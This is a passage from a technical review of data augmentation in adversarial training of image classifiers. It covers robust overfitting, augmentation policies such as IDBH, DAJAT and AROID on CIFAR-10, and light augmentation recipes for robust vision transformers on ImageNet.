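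To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to each class's score on attacked test images, then how similar these contributions were between classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Between the best epoch and the last, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%, and their index of shared features fell from 25.6 to 9.0. With ε = 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the index hardly changed. These results are correlations, but a simplified mathematical model with three classes is consistent with them. In the model, adversarial training with a large enough ε gives shared features no weight, even though using them would always improve robust accuracy. Softer labels, which spread some probability over other classes, raise the ε at which this happens.

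Wei and colleagues tested soft labels from a second network, the teacher, and found that both the shared features and robust accuracy persisted until the end of training. They did not test CutMix, but CutMix and MixUp also use soft labels, whereas Cutout leaves the label unchanged. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Cutout overfitted and those trained with CutMix or MixUp did not, as expected under this account.

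Soft labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A teacher network's labels can reflect that a particular car looks a little like a truck, whereas CutMix pairs pictures at random. Gowal and colleagues had also tried label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of the label's weight evenly across all classes. Robust accuracy stayed between 50.3% and 51.3%, with no trend, against 50.8% without smoothing. This suggests that softer labels alone do little for robust accuracy at the best epoch, but because they stopped training early, the result doesn't show whether smoothing reduces overfitting later.

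Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace robust overfitting to particular training images, those that are atypical of their class or carry a wrong label. They first show for a linear classifier that an attack makes hard images harder by a greater amount than easy ones. Let m be the score by which the classifier favours the correct class. Apart from a factor for the size of the image, the strength with which an image pulls on the weights is

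1 − σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and an attack reduces m. Suppose that it reduces m by 1. For an easy image with m = 5, the pull rises from 0.007 to 0.018, which is still negligible. For a hard image with m = 0.5, it rises from 0.38 to 0.62. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network strongly towards the images from which it has least to learn.

Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same imbalance in deep networks. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and followed the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest images did not change. They concluded that the network was memorising individual hard images. They also tried removing hard images from the training set at epoch 100,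 and robust test accuracy improved. This is stronger evidence than the simultaneous changes in accuracy, because they altered the suspected cause and measured the effect. Removing hard images helped ordinary training less.

Since it is difficult to know how many images to remove, Lee and colleagues keep them all and soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. CutMix does something similar without measuring difficulty. It combines a hard image with a different image in each epoch and mixes their labels, so the network has no fixed pair of image and label to memorise. Lee and colleagues' account also implies a limit to the benefit of augmentation, because changes that make easy images hard would add to the images that a network can fit only by memorising them.

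## Tests of how hard and how varied augmentations should be

Rebuffi and colleagues needed weight averaging to make CutMix useful. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, raised robust accuracy without it by choosing augmentations for their hardness and diversity. An augmentation is hard if it makes images easier to attack, and diverse if it produces many different versions of each image.

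### Measuring hardness

Li and Spratling adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, then attacked it with 50 steps of PGD on the test images, both as they were and after augmentation. Hardness is the ratio of the two results:

hardness = robust accuracy on the original images / robust accuracy on the augmented images

The network's robust accuracy on the original images was 46.93%. If an augmentation lowers it to 30%, its hardness is 46.93 / 30 = 1.56. Rotating the images by 15 degrees or blanking out a square 11 pixels wide has about this effect, so hardness can be used to compare operations measured in different units. Li and Spratling defined seven levels of hardness, from 1.04 to 3.12, and found the strength at which each operation reaches each level.

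Li and Spratling adapted the ratio from *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), a study of ordinary training in which neither property alone predicted how well an augmentation worked. *AugMax* (2021) searched for the mixture of random operations that raises the loss most, so that images would be both varied and hard. Li and Spratling contrast their findings with both papers, which they read as favouring as much hardness as possible. That description fits *AugMax* better than *Affinity and Diversity*, which concluded that the best augmentations combine variety with closeness to the original data. Li and Spratling reached a similar conclusion.

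### Varying one property at a time

Li and Spratling ran these experiments on a WRN-34-1, a deep but very narrow network, trained for 200 epochs against a ten-step attack with ε = 8/255. They applied each augmentation to a random half of the images. To vary only hardness, they fixed everything else about the augmentation. Cutout, for example, always blanked out a square in the same place.

As hardness rose, the gap between the best and the last checkpoint (the weights saved after an epoch) narrowed. For a few operations, mild settings raised both clean and robust accuracy. Harder settings lowered clean accuracy but still raised robust accuracy, and beyond some limit both fell. The evidence for the decline in both comes from stacks of several augmentations, where diversity increased along with hardness. Li and Spratling argue that diversity cannot have caused the decline, since it helped in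 their other experiments.

The pattern did not hold for changes in colour saturation or for horizontal or vertical shifts of the image. These three operations helped at other levels of hardness but not at 1.34. At that level the colour operation turns pictures almost grey, which may reduce their variety. The object is usually in the centre, so a shift mostly pushes background out of the frame, and a larger shift may not make the picture much harder to learn. Li and Spratling acknowledge these exceptions as a defect in their measure.

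Diversity has no comparable formula, so they varied it in three ways while keeping hardness roughly constant:

- **Type.** For each image they drew one operation from a pool of up to ten. Clean and robust accuracy at the last checkpoint rose with the size of the pool, most clearly for harder operations.
- **Position.** They let the blanked-out or cropped region move from image to image. This raised both accuracies at almost every level of hardness.
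- **Strength.** They drew the strength from a wider range around the same average. Clean accuracy rose for nearly every operation, but robust accuracy clearly rose only for rotation and for the fixed-position versions of cropping and Cutout.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) supports the result about augmentation type. On a version of CIFAR-10 where some classes have far fewer images than others, changing the contrast was the only RandAugment operation that improved robust accuracy when used alone. Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize clearly reduced it when used alone, but adding them to the pool of operations still helped.

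Relying on PGD weakens both sets of results. In one later comparison, a CutMix network had a robust accuracy of 60.1% under PGD and 53.3% under AutoAttack, a gap twice as large as for pad-and-crop. Li and Spratling also reported mainly the last checkpoint, which favours any method that reduces robust overfitting. They therefore used AutoAttack and reported both checkpoints for their finished augmentation.

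### Cropshift and IDBH

Pad-and-crop links which part of the image is kept to where that part is placed. Li and Spratling designed Cropshift as a replacement that varies the two separately.

1. Choose a strength N, the total number of rows and columns to remove.
2. Divide N at random between rows and columns, and between opposite edges.
3. Cut out the remaining rectangle.
4. Place it at a random position on a black 32×32 image.

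With N = 8, one draw might remove three columns and five rows, leaving a piece 29 pixels wide and 27 high. The different ways to divide the eight lines between columns and rows, and the different positions for the piece, give 3,333 possible results in total, compared with 81 for pad-and-crop.

Cropshift is one layer of their full policy, IDBH (Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness). For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IDBH works as follows:

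1. Mirror the image with probability 0.5.
2. Apply Cropshift with probability 10/11 and a random strength from 1 to 10.
3. Apply one colour or shape operation. Three-quarters of the probability goes to colour, brightness, contrast and similar changes, and the rest to slight shears and rotations.
4. Apply Random Erasing to 2–33% of the area, always in the "strong" version and half of the time in the "weak" one.

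Li and Spratling chose these settings by comparing 80 combinations. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Augmentation | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Best, with weight averaging | Last, with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% | 42.93% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% | 48.76% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% | 47.50% |
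| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% | 49.59% |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% | 48.94% | 51.73% | 49.88% |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% | 50.77% |

Without averaging or early stopping, strong IDBH's robust accuracy at the end of training was 1.8 points above that of pad-and-crop's best checkpoint. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 84.0% against 82.5% when comparing best checkpoints. Li and Spratling picked the best checkpoints using the test images, which slightly inflates those results for every method. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports nearly the same robust accuracy for IDBH, 50.66% at the best checkpoint and 50.00% at the last. With weight averaging and a changed training recipe, IDBH reached 52.30% at both.

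CutMix behaved differently here than in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues. It helped without averaging, and the averaged network still lost three points by the end of training. Milder mixing may be the reason. Li and Spratling chose α = 0.25, at which about 60% of mixtures take at least 90% of their area from one picture. Such mixing does less damage but also protects less against overfitting, and Rebuffi and colleagues got their best results with large patches.

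Cropshift accounts for only part of the gain. When Li and Spratling replaced it with pad-and-crop in IDBH and retuned the augmentation, robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points, both with and without averaging. The choice of network mattered more. On the WRN-34-10, strong IDBH raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83%, even with settings tuned for the ResNet-18. On the WRN-34-1, which is a tenth as wide, the gain was one point and required a milder version without Random Erasing. AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 2.5 points on the WRN-34-1, although it had helped on the ResNet-18.

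The gain on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was much larger, from 47.48% to 54.56%. The SVHN baseline used no augmentation, and Li and Spratling searched for a separate policy, which never mirrors the digits.

### Separate normalisation for simple and complex augmentations

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) starts from the finding that, with its training recipe, switching from pad-and-crop to AutoAugment lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 50.00% to 48.11% and that of a WRN-34-10 from 55.58% to 53.99%. (These figures come from the GAMA attack, which gave results up to about half a point higher than AutoAttack in the paper's experiments.) When the test images were also altered with AutoAugment, the ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment reached 43.22%, compared with 37.07% for the one trained with pad-and-crop,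 so the network had learned from the altered images, but what it learned carried over poorly to unaltered ones.

They explain this with a bound from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

error on test images ≤ error on augmented images + ½ · distance between the two kinds of image + c

Here c is the combined error of the best single network on both kinds of image. More varied augmentation can lower the error on augmented images by reducing overfitting, but stronger changes increase the distance. A larger network can reduce both the error on augmented images and c. Addepalli and colleagues did not calculate these terms, so the bound provides a framework for the argument but does not predict which augmentations will work.

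Their method, DAJAT (Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training), keeps simple and complex augmentations partly separate inside one network. It relies on batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each feature using its mean and spread over the current batch, then multiplies and shifts it by learned numbers. In the recommended version, each training step does the following:

1. Make one pad-and-crop version of each image and two AutoAugment versions.
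2. Attack each version separately with two steps.
3. Run all the versions through the same convolutions, but use one set of batch-normalisation values for pad-and-crop and another for AutoAugment.
4. Average the TRADES losses of the three versions and add a penalty when the network's class probabilities differ between the unattacked versions.

At test time the network uses only the pad-and-crop values. Two-step attacks can make training unstable, so ε grows steadily during training while the learning rate falls. The recipe also includes weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Before each update, AWP shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, so that training favours solutions that tolerate small weight changes.

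Separate normalisation was essential. When Addepalli and colleagues used a single set of normalisation values with three AutoAugment versions, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57%. It fell to 4.20% when they also removed the penalty on differing predictions.

On the ResNet-18, DAJAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.80% for two-step training with pad-and-crop to 51.48%, and clean accuracy from 82.4% to 86.0%. It took 219 seconds per epoch, 2.3 times as long as the two-step training. A conventional ten-step recipe with pad-and-crop, AWP and weight averaging took 228 seconds per epoch. After 110 epochs, as many as DAJAT used, it reached 49.67% under AutoAttack. After 200 epochs it reached 51.45%, level with DAJAT, but its clean accuracy was only 82.0%. With 200 epochs and more attack steps, DAJAT reached 52.50% under AutoAttack.

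The gain in clean accuracy is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that variety caused the gain in robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues also trained their network on two pad-and-crop versions of each image, with no complex augmentation. They report a robust accuracy of 49.88% in one comparison and 51.30% in another, and do not explain the difference. Replacing one of the pad-and-crop versions with an AutoAugment version gave about 51.2% in both comparisons. Compared with the 51.30% result, AutoAugment did not improve robust accuracy, though it still raised clean accuracy by more than a percentage point.

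### Learning the policy during training

IDBH uses the same augmentation probabilities for every image throughout training. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) replaced them with a second neural network, the policy network, which chooses augmentations for each image and changes its choices during training.

The policy network receives an image and gives four sets of probabilities, for mirroring, Cropshift, a colour or shape operation, and erasing. The trainer draws one option from each set, applies them in order, attacks the result and updates the classifier as usual. At regular intervals the trainer also updates the policy network. It draws several combinations for each image and scores each of them:

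score = vulnerability − λ · affinity

Vulnerability is how much an attack raises the classifier's loss on the augmented image. Affinity is how much the augmentation alone raises the loss of a separate, ordinarily trained network. Despite the name, a high affinity means that the image has moved away from the original data. A large λ therefore keeps the augmentations mild. The operations have no usable gradient, so the update makes combinations that scored above the image's average more likely and the others less likely. A further penalty stops any option from becoming too likely or too rare.

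On a WRN-34-10 without weight averaging, AROID reached 55.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.26% for pad-and-crop, 53.38% for CutMix and 55.29% for IDBH. Its clean accuracy was 89.0%, three points above pad-and-crop. With weight averaging, AROID's lead over CutMix shrank from 2.5 points to 0.6 (56.67% against 56.03%). On a ResNet-18, AROID and IDBH were practically equal, at 50.57% and 50.47%.

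AROID's main advantage over IDBH is that it needs less compute to find a policy. Li and colleagues report 412 GPU hours for the IDBH search and 9.5 for AROID on the same type of processor. The AROID figure covers one run, and a new network or dataset usually needs a few more to choose λ. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 11 passes per image in each epoch, and AROID adds at most about 4.8, or 43.6%. Updating the policy less often cut the overhead to about 10% and still gave 50.52% on the ResNet-18. Reusing a finished policy on a new network of the same kind added almost no compute and gave 55.61% on the WRN-34-10.

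Choosing augmentations at random from the same menu gave 49.18% robust accuracy on the ResNet-18, one point more than pad-and-crop, and the learned policy added another 1.4 points. Dropping vulnerability from the score lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and dropping affinity lowered it by 1.2. Without the penalty that preserves variety, the policy network got stuck on a few options and robust accuracy fell to about 22%. The search therefore needs the penalty, but this result does not measure the value of variety itself, and strengthening the penalty brought no clear benefit.

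The learned policies favoured colour operations such as Equalize and Sharpness over Rotate, Solarize and Posterize, consistent with Rebuffi and colleagues' finding that strong Posterize does harm. Large erasures were rare until the learning rate first dropped, which is also when robust overfitting usually begins. For the WRN-34-10, however, Li and colleagues lowered λ whenever they lowered the learning rate, which encouraged harder augmentation from that point on, so the timing does not by itself show that the policy network learned when protection was needed.

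### Whether hardness explains the results

Li and Spratling measured hardness on a separate network from the one whose result they wanted to explain, so hardness is not just another name for success. It also explains why networks differ, since a narrow network reaches its limit at a lower hardness. But the theory does not predict where the limit lies. A harder augmentation is judged to be below the limit if robust accuracy rises and above it if robust accuracy falls, so almost any result fits the theory. This is why IDBH needed a search and AROID needs a tuned λ.

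The experiments also did not fully separate hardness from diversity. Each augmentation changed a random half of the images, so even a fixed augmentation gave the network two versions of each image, and a harder setting made those versions differ more. Some of the benefit credited to hardness may therefore come from diversity.

The work of Lee and colleagues on hard training images gives partial evidence that difficulty is not useful in itself. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although it lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. They also trained networks on each group alone. In ordinary training, the two groups gave similar accuracies of 77.6% and 78.5%. In adversarial training, the easy images gave a robust accuracy of 39.56% and the hard ones 8.68%, which is worse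 than guessing.

These results concern hard photographs rather than hard augmentations, so they do not contradict Li and Spratling. They do suggest why hard augmentations help and hard photographs don't. When Lee and colleagues included the 5,000 hardest images in training, the network could learn to classify up to 100% of them correctly under attack, but when they left the images out, it classified none of them correctly. The network had memorised the images it trained on, and a varied augmentation makes this more difficult by changing the picture in every epoch. On this view, most of the benefit comes from variety, and hardness matters mainly because very mild changes add little variety and very strong ones destroy what the network should learn.

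Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to labels that name only one class. Softer labels may help, but the IDBH results show that they are not necessary to reduce this overfitting. The strong version of IDBH leaves the labels unchanged, and it lost only 0.75 points between the best and last checkpoints, less than half as much as CutMix, which mixes labels.

### Measured effects on CIFAR-10

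Pad-and-crop is already a valuable augmentation. In experiments by Addepalli and colleagues, leaving it out lowered robust accuracy by 6.8 points, more than any later refinement added. In *TASER* (2026), mirroring and cropping the training images raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES from 22.0% to 34.4%.

The studies disagree most about CutMix and AutoAugment. CutMix lost 8.4 points in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments even with weight averaging, so averaging alone does not guarantee a benefit. They used a small network and only 110 epochs, while Li and Spratling gave CutMix extra training time. After changes to the recipe, including a different activation function, CutMix lost 2.4 points. Addepalli and colleagues' recipe also prevented nearly all robust overfitting before they added any strong augmentation, which left AutoAugment less to improve. That cannot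 be the whole explanation, because IDBH still added 1.7 points to a ResNet-18 trained with AWP.

The table shows the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from each study's own pad-and-crop baseline. Results are for the best checkpoint, except those from Addepalli and colleagues, which are for the reported model. "Alongside" means DAJAT combined two versions made with the augmentation and one made with pad-and-crop. A dash means the study gives no result for that setting.

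| Augmentation | Li and Spratling, ResNet-18 | Addepalli and colleagues, ResNet-18, alone | Addepalli and colleagues, ResNet-18, alongside | Li and colleagues, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −6.8 | −8.9 | – |
| Pad-and-crop | 0 | 0 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Cutout | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| CutMix | +1.5 | −8.4 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| MixUp | – | −4.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Colour jitter | – | −1.2 | +1.6 | – |
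| AutoAugment | +0.9 | −1.9 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| RandAugment | – | −5.3 | +1.3 | – |
| AugMix | – | −1.2 | +0.5 | – |
| TrivialAugment (one random operation at a random strength) | +0.6 | – | – | +1.6 |
| IDBH | +2.5 | – | – | +3.0 |
| AROID | – | – | – | +3.7 |

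## Training robust vision transformers with light augmentation

Vision transformers depend on heavy augmentation in ordinary training. Unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, so they have to learn this from data and easily overfit, even on ImageNet. Researchers therefore kept the heavy augmentation when they began to train transformers adversarially, and some of their networks learned almost nothing. Bai, Mei and colleagues solved this by introducing the augmentation gradually. A year later, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal dropped the heavy augmentation and obtained higher robust accuracy.

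### Collapse under heavy augmentation

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared a ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%), and AutoAttack with ε = 4/255 reduced both to 0%. Bai and colleagues then trained both adversarially for 100 epochs with a one-step attack, for a total of 200 passes per image.

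At first, each network kept its usual training recipe. The ResNet-50 used no strong augmentation and trained normally. DeiT-S used RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and its training collapsed, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Bai and colleagues blamed too much regularisation, which means making the training images harder to fit so that the network does better on new ones. Heavy augmentation and adversarial attacks both do this, and together they made the images too hard for DeiT-S to learn.

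Their remedy was to increase augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's magnitude from 1 to 9. Accuracy under the five-step attack rose to about 44%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.50%. The other 90 epochs used full-strength augmentation, so the collapse was a problem of the first few epochs, and the network could train on the hard images once it had learned something from easier ones.

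Bai and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe, which lacks strong augmentation. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. The recipe also replaced AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with a simpler optimiser that Bai and colleagues considered unsuitable for transformers. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from weaker augmentation, though the result seemed to show that transformers need heavy augmentation even in adversarial training.

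Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 also became very unstable with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and sometimes collapsed. GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.41% to 35.51%, level with DeiT-S.

### Sixteen combinations on ImageNet-100

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention operates between features instead of between patches. It also has a ConvStem as standard. In ordinary training, the 26-million-weight XCiT-S12 reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for a ResNet-50. In adversarial training with its usual recipe, it reached only 28.70% under AutoAttack, well below the ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues. That recipe combined MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing with a weight decay of 0.05.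 (Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.)

To search for a better recipe with less compute, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Most were XCiT-N12 networks, which have only three million weights. The researchers measured robust accuracy with only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the figures are somewhat higher than they would be under full AutoAttack.

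They first tried ε warm-up, which steadily raises the perturbation budget to its full value over the first epochs. The reasoning is the same as for Bai and colleagues' gradual augmentation, but warm-up makes the attack easier at first instead of the images. Robust accuracy was 30.48% without warm-up, 33.84% with 10 epochs, 34.88% with 20 and 34.54% with 30. Clean accuracy rose from 48.46% without warm-up to 56.10% with 20 epochs.

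They then tested all 16 combinations of the four heavy augmentations. Every run also used random cropping and resizing, mirroring and colour jitter, which make up the "light" augmentation of the title. The table gives robust accuracy.

| | Nothing else | Random Erasing | RandAugment | RandAugment and Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither MixUp nor CutMix | 39.22% | 39.22% | 37.64% | 37.62% |
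| MixUp | 38.56% | 38.26% | 36.74% | 35.70% |
| CutMix | 36.30% | 35.74% | 32.92% | 32.40% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 38.18% | 37.20% | 36.06% | 35.38% |

No combination beat light augmentation alone, and using all four methods lowered robust accuracy by 3.84 points. Averaged over the eight pairs of runs that differ only in that method, CutMix and RandAugment each lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points and Random Erasing lowered it by 0.5. MixUp lowered it by 1.1 points in runs without CutMix but raised it by 2.4 points in runs with CutMix. MixUp probably helped in those runs because common training software applies only one of the two to each batch, so adding MixUp means using CutMix less often.

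This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on CIFAR-10, where Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues had found CutMix the best of these methods and MixUp much less useful. Network size may be part of the reason, since their experiments also showed that CutMix lowers the clean accuracy of small networks, and XCiT-N12 is tiny. Its clean accuracy fell from 66.78% with light augmentation to 55.96% with all four heavy methods, a much bigger drop than in robust accuracy.

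Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from one training run and 5,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The gap between light augmentation and each of the four heavy methods is much larger than that.

The last experiment on ImageNet-100 varied weight decay while keeping augmentation light. According to *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, robust accuracy stayed between 38.7% and 39.9% for weight decay values from 0 to 0.1, rose to 42.02% at 0.5 and fell to 40.88% at 1.0. The run with the usual value of 0.05 seems to repeat the best setting from the augmentation experiment, and its 39.30% is almost identical to the earlier 39.22%, which suggests that results vary little from run to run.

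Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that strong weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularisation lost by removing heavy augmentation. They did not test strong weight decay with heavy augmentation, so the heavy-augmentation recipe did not get the same tuning.

### The light recipe on full ImageNet

The final recipe combines light augmentation, a ten-epoch ε warm-up and a weight decay of 0.5. Debenedetti and colleagues shortened the warm-up from 20 epochs because an ImageNet epoch contains about ten times as many images as an ImageNet-100 epoch. They trained XCiT-S12 for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, or 220 passes per image, and introduced the changes one after another.

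| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy augmentation, weight decay 0.05 | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| With ε warm-up added | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| With light augmentation instead of heavy | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| With weight decay raised to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. It helped far more here than on ImageNet-100, even though the network was larger and had more data. The gain from ε warm-up shrank from 4.4 points to 0.7. Adding Random Erasing to the finished recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.60%, although it had made no difference on ImageNet-100.

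At the time, the best ImageNet model on RobustBench was a Wide ResNet with 68 million weights and a robust accuracy of 38.14%. XCiT-S12 beat it by 3.6 percentage points with fewer than half as many weights. To check that the result did not come from a weakness in AutoAttack, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at its four attacks separately. After the two versions of APGD had run, FAB changed the model's prediction on only one more image, and Square Attack, which does not need gradients, changed none. If the model had seemed robust only because its gradients misled the other attacks, Square Attack should have changed more predictions.

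Larger versions did better still. XCiT-M12, with 46 million weights, reached 45.24%. XCiT-L12, with 104 million, reached only 43.78% when trained with a one-step attack, but 47.60% with a two-step attack. The one-step XCiT-L12 did better than XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD (52.22% against 51.50%) but worse under APGD (46.14% against 47.58%), so even with light augmentation, one-step training could produce gains against a weak attack that did not hold against a stronger one.

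### DeiT-S, PoolFormer and ConvNeXt-T

Debenedetti and colleagues also compared the heavy and light recipes on three other networks. The last two columns of the table show how the same choices of augmentation and weight decay affect ordinary training.

| Network | Robust, heavy | Robust, light | Clean, heavy | Clean, light | Ordinary training, heavy | Ordinary training, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
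| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 71.68% | 72.34% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 66.30% | 66.80% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 65.88% | 66.16% | 76.84% | 75.74% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% | 44.44% | 0.08% | 71.64% | 79.87% | 77.70% |

The heavy recipe beat the light one by one to two points for every network in ordinary training. Adversarial training reversed this for every network, though the size of the light recipe's advantage varied greatly.

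ConvNeXt-T collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under the heavy recipe, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and adding ε warm-up did not prevent this. With the light recipe it was the most robust of the four. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so a transformer's lack of built-in assumptions about images cannot explain the failure. Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, and their standard attack had two steps, so one-step training is probably not the sole cause either.

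Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S without the collapse that Bai and colleagues had seen with a similar recipe. They suspected that the difference came from their learning rate, which they raised to its full value over ten epochs instead of five. They did not test this, but it fits the evidence that the collapse begins early in training. Their light recipe also beat the gradual augmentation of Bai and colleagues, by 37.90% to 35.50%, although the two recipes also differed in weight decay and ε warm-up.

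PoolFormer, which replaces attention with simple averaging over neighbouring patches, gained only 0.6 points. It was unstable with a weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues kept the usual 0.05 and changed only the augmentation and the ε warm-up. Since warm-up alone had given XCiT-S12 a gain of the same size, lighter augmentation may have contributed nothing. The recipe helped PoolFormer more when the limit applied to the perturbation's overall length (ℓ2), raising robust accuracy from 32.10% to 36.04%. In the same setting, robust accuracy rose from 31.10% to 36.20% for DeiT-S and from 29.38% to 39.94% for XCiT-S12, while ConvNeXt-T again collapsed with the heavy recipe and reached 41.44% with the light one.

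### Transfer to smaller datasets

To test whether the advantage carries over to other images, Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on ImageNet with each recipe and then fine-tuned it adversarially for 20 epochs on four smaller datasets. They used the CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255 throughout. At this budget, the heavy recipe failed on ImageNet until they added ε warm-up. They also had to increase the light recipe's attack steps from one to two because of label leaking, in which the perturbation gives the network clues to the correct class.

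| Dataset | Clean, heavy | Clean, light | Robust, heavy | Robust, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 86.18% | 87.59% | 58.84% | 61.74% |
| Oxford Flowers | 76.26% | 82.86% | 42.42% | 47.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.07% | 90.06% | 54.37% | 56.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.44% | 67.34% | 30.97% | 32.19% |

The model pre-trained with the light recipe had higher clean and robust accuracy on all four datasets. The gains in robust accuracy were smaller than on ImageNet, from 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 to 5.5 on Oxford Flowers. Pre-training mattered much more than the choice of recipe. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 300 epochs, its robust accuracy was only 39.49%, almost 17 points lower than after pre-training with the light recipe.

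### Why lighter augmentation might help

Debenedetti and colleagues, like Bai and colleagues, argued that adversarial training already regularises the network, so adding heavy augmentation is too much. The collapses fit this explanation, but the weight-decay result does not fit easily. A tenfold increase in weight decay added three points on ImageNet, when it should have done harm if the network already had too much regularisation. Either the light recipe had removed too much regularisation, or different kinds of regularisation are not interchangeable. Neither study tested the explanation directly, for instance by comparing the gap between training and test accuracy under light and heavy augmentation.

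Debenedetti and colleagues also pointed to the limited capacity of the network. Adversarial training already needs a larger network than ordinary training, and a network trained on heavily augmented images also uses some of its capacity on images unlike those in the test set. Comparing the two recipes on small and large versions of the same network would test this explanation, but they trained the larger XCiTs only with the light recipe.

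The existing results only partly support the capacity argument. The tiny XCiT-N12 lost 11 points of clean accuracy under heavy augmentation, as expected of a network too small for its task. But on full ImageNet, changing the augmentation barely affected the clean accuracy of XCiT-S12, while its robust accuracy under strong attacks differed by more than nine points. DeiT-S shows a similar pattern. A shortage of capacity should have lowered the clean accuracy of these two networks too.

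Debenedetti and colleagues' remaining explanation accounts for this pattern, and it is the only one they tested with measurements. A one-step attack may miss the most damaging perturbations, so they measured how close an attack with k steps comes to a much stronger one with 200 steps:

d_k = (L_k − L₂₀₀) / L₂₀₀

L_k is the network's loss on an image after a k-step PGD attack. If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0 (invented numbers), then d₁ = (1.8 − 2.0) / 2.0 = −0.1, so the loss is 10% lower after the one-step attack than after the 200-step attack. A value near zero means the one-step attack is almost as strong as the 200-step attack.

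They first checked that 200 steps are enough. They attacked 32 images from 20 random starting points each, with up to 500 steps. The loss stopped rising after about 100 steps and ended at nearly the same value from every start. They then measured d_k for attacks of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps on all 50,000 validation images, at regular intervals during training.

One-step attacks came closest to full strength against XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe. They were weaker against the ResNet-50 and weakest against XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation and ε warm-up. The heavily augmented network therefore trained on perturbations much weaker than the worst case. It could learn to classify these correctly without becoming robust to AutoAttack, and without necessarily losing clean accuracy.

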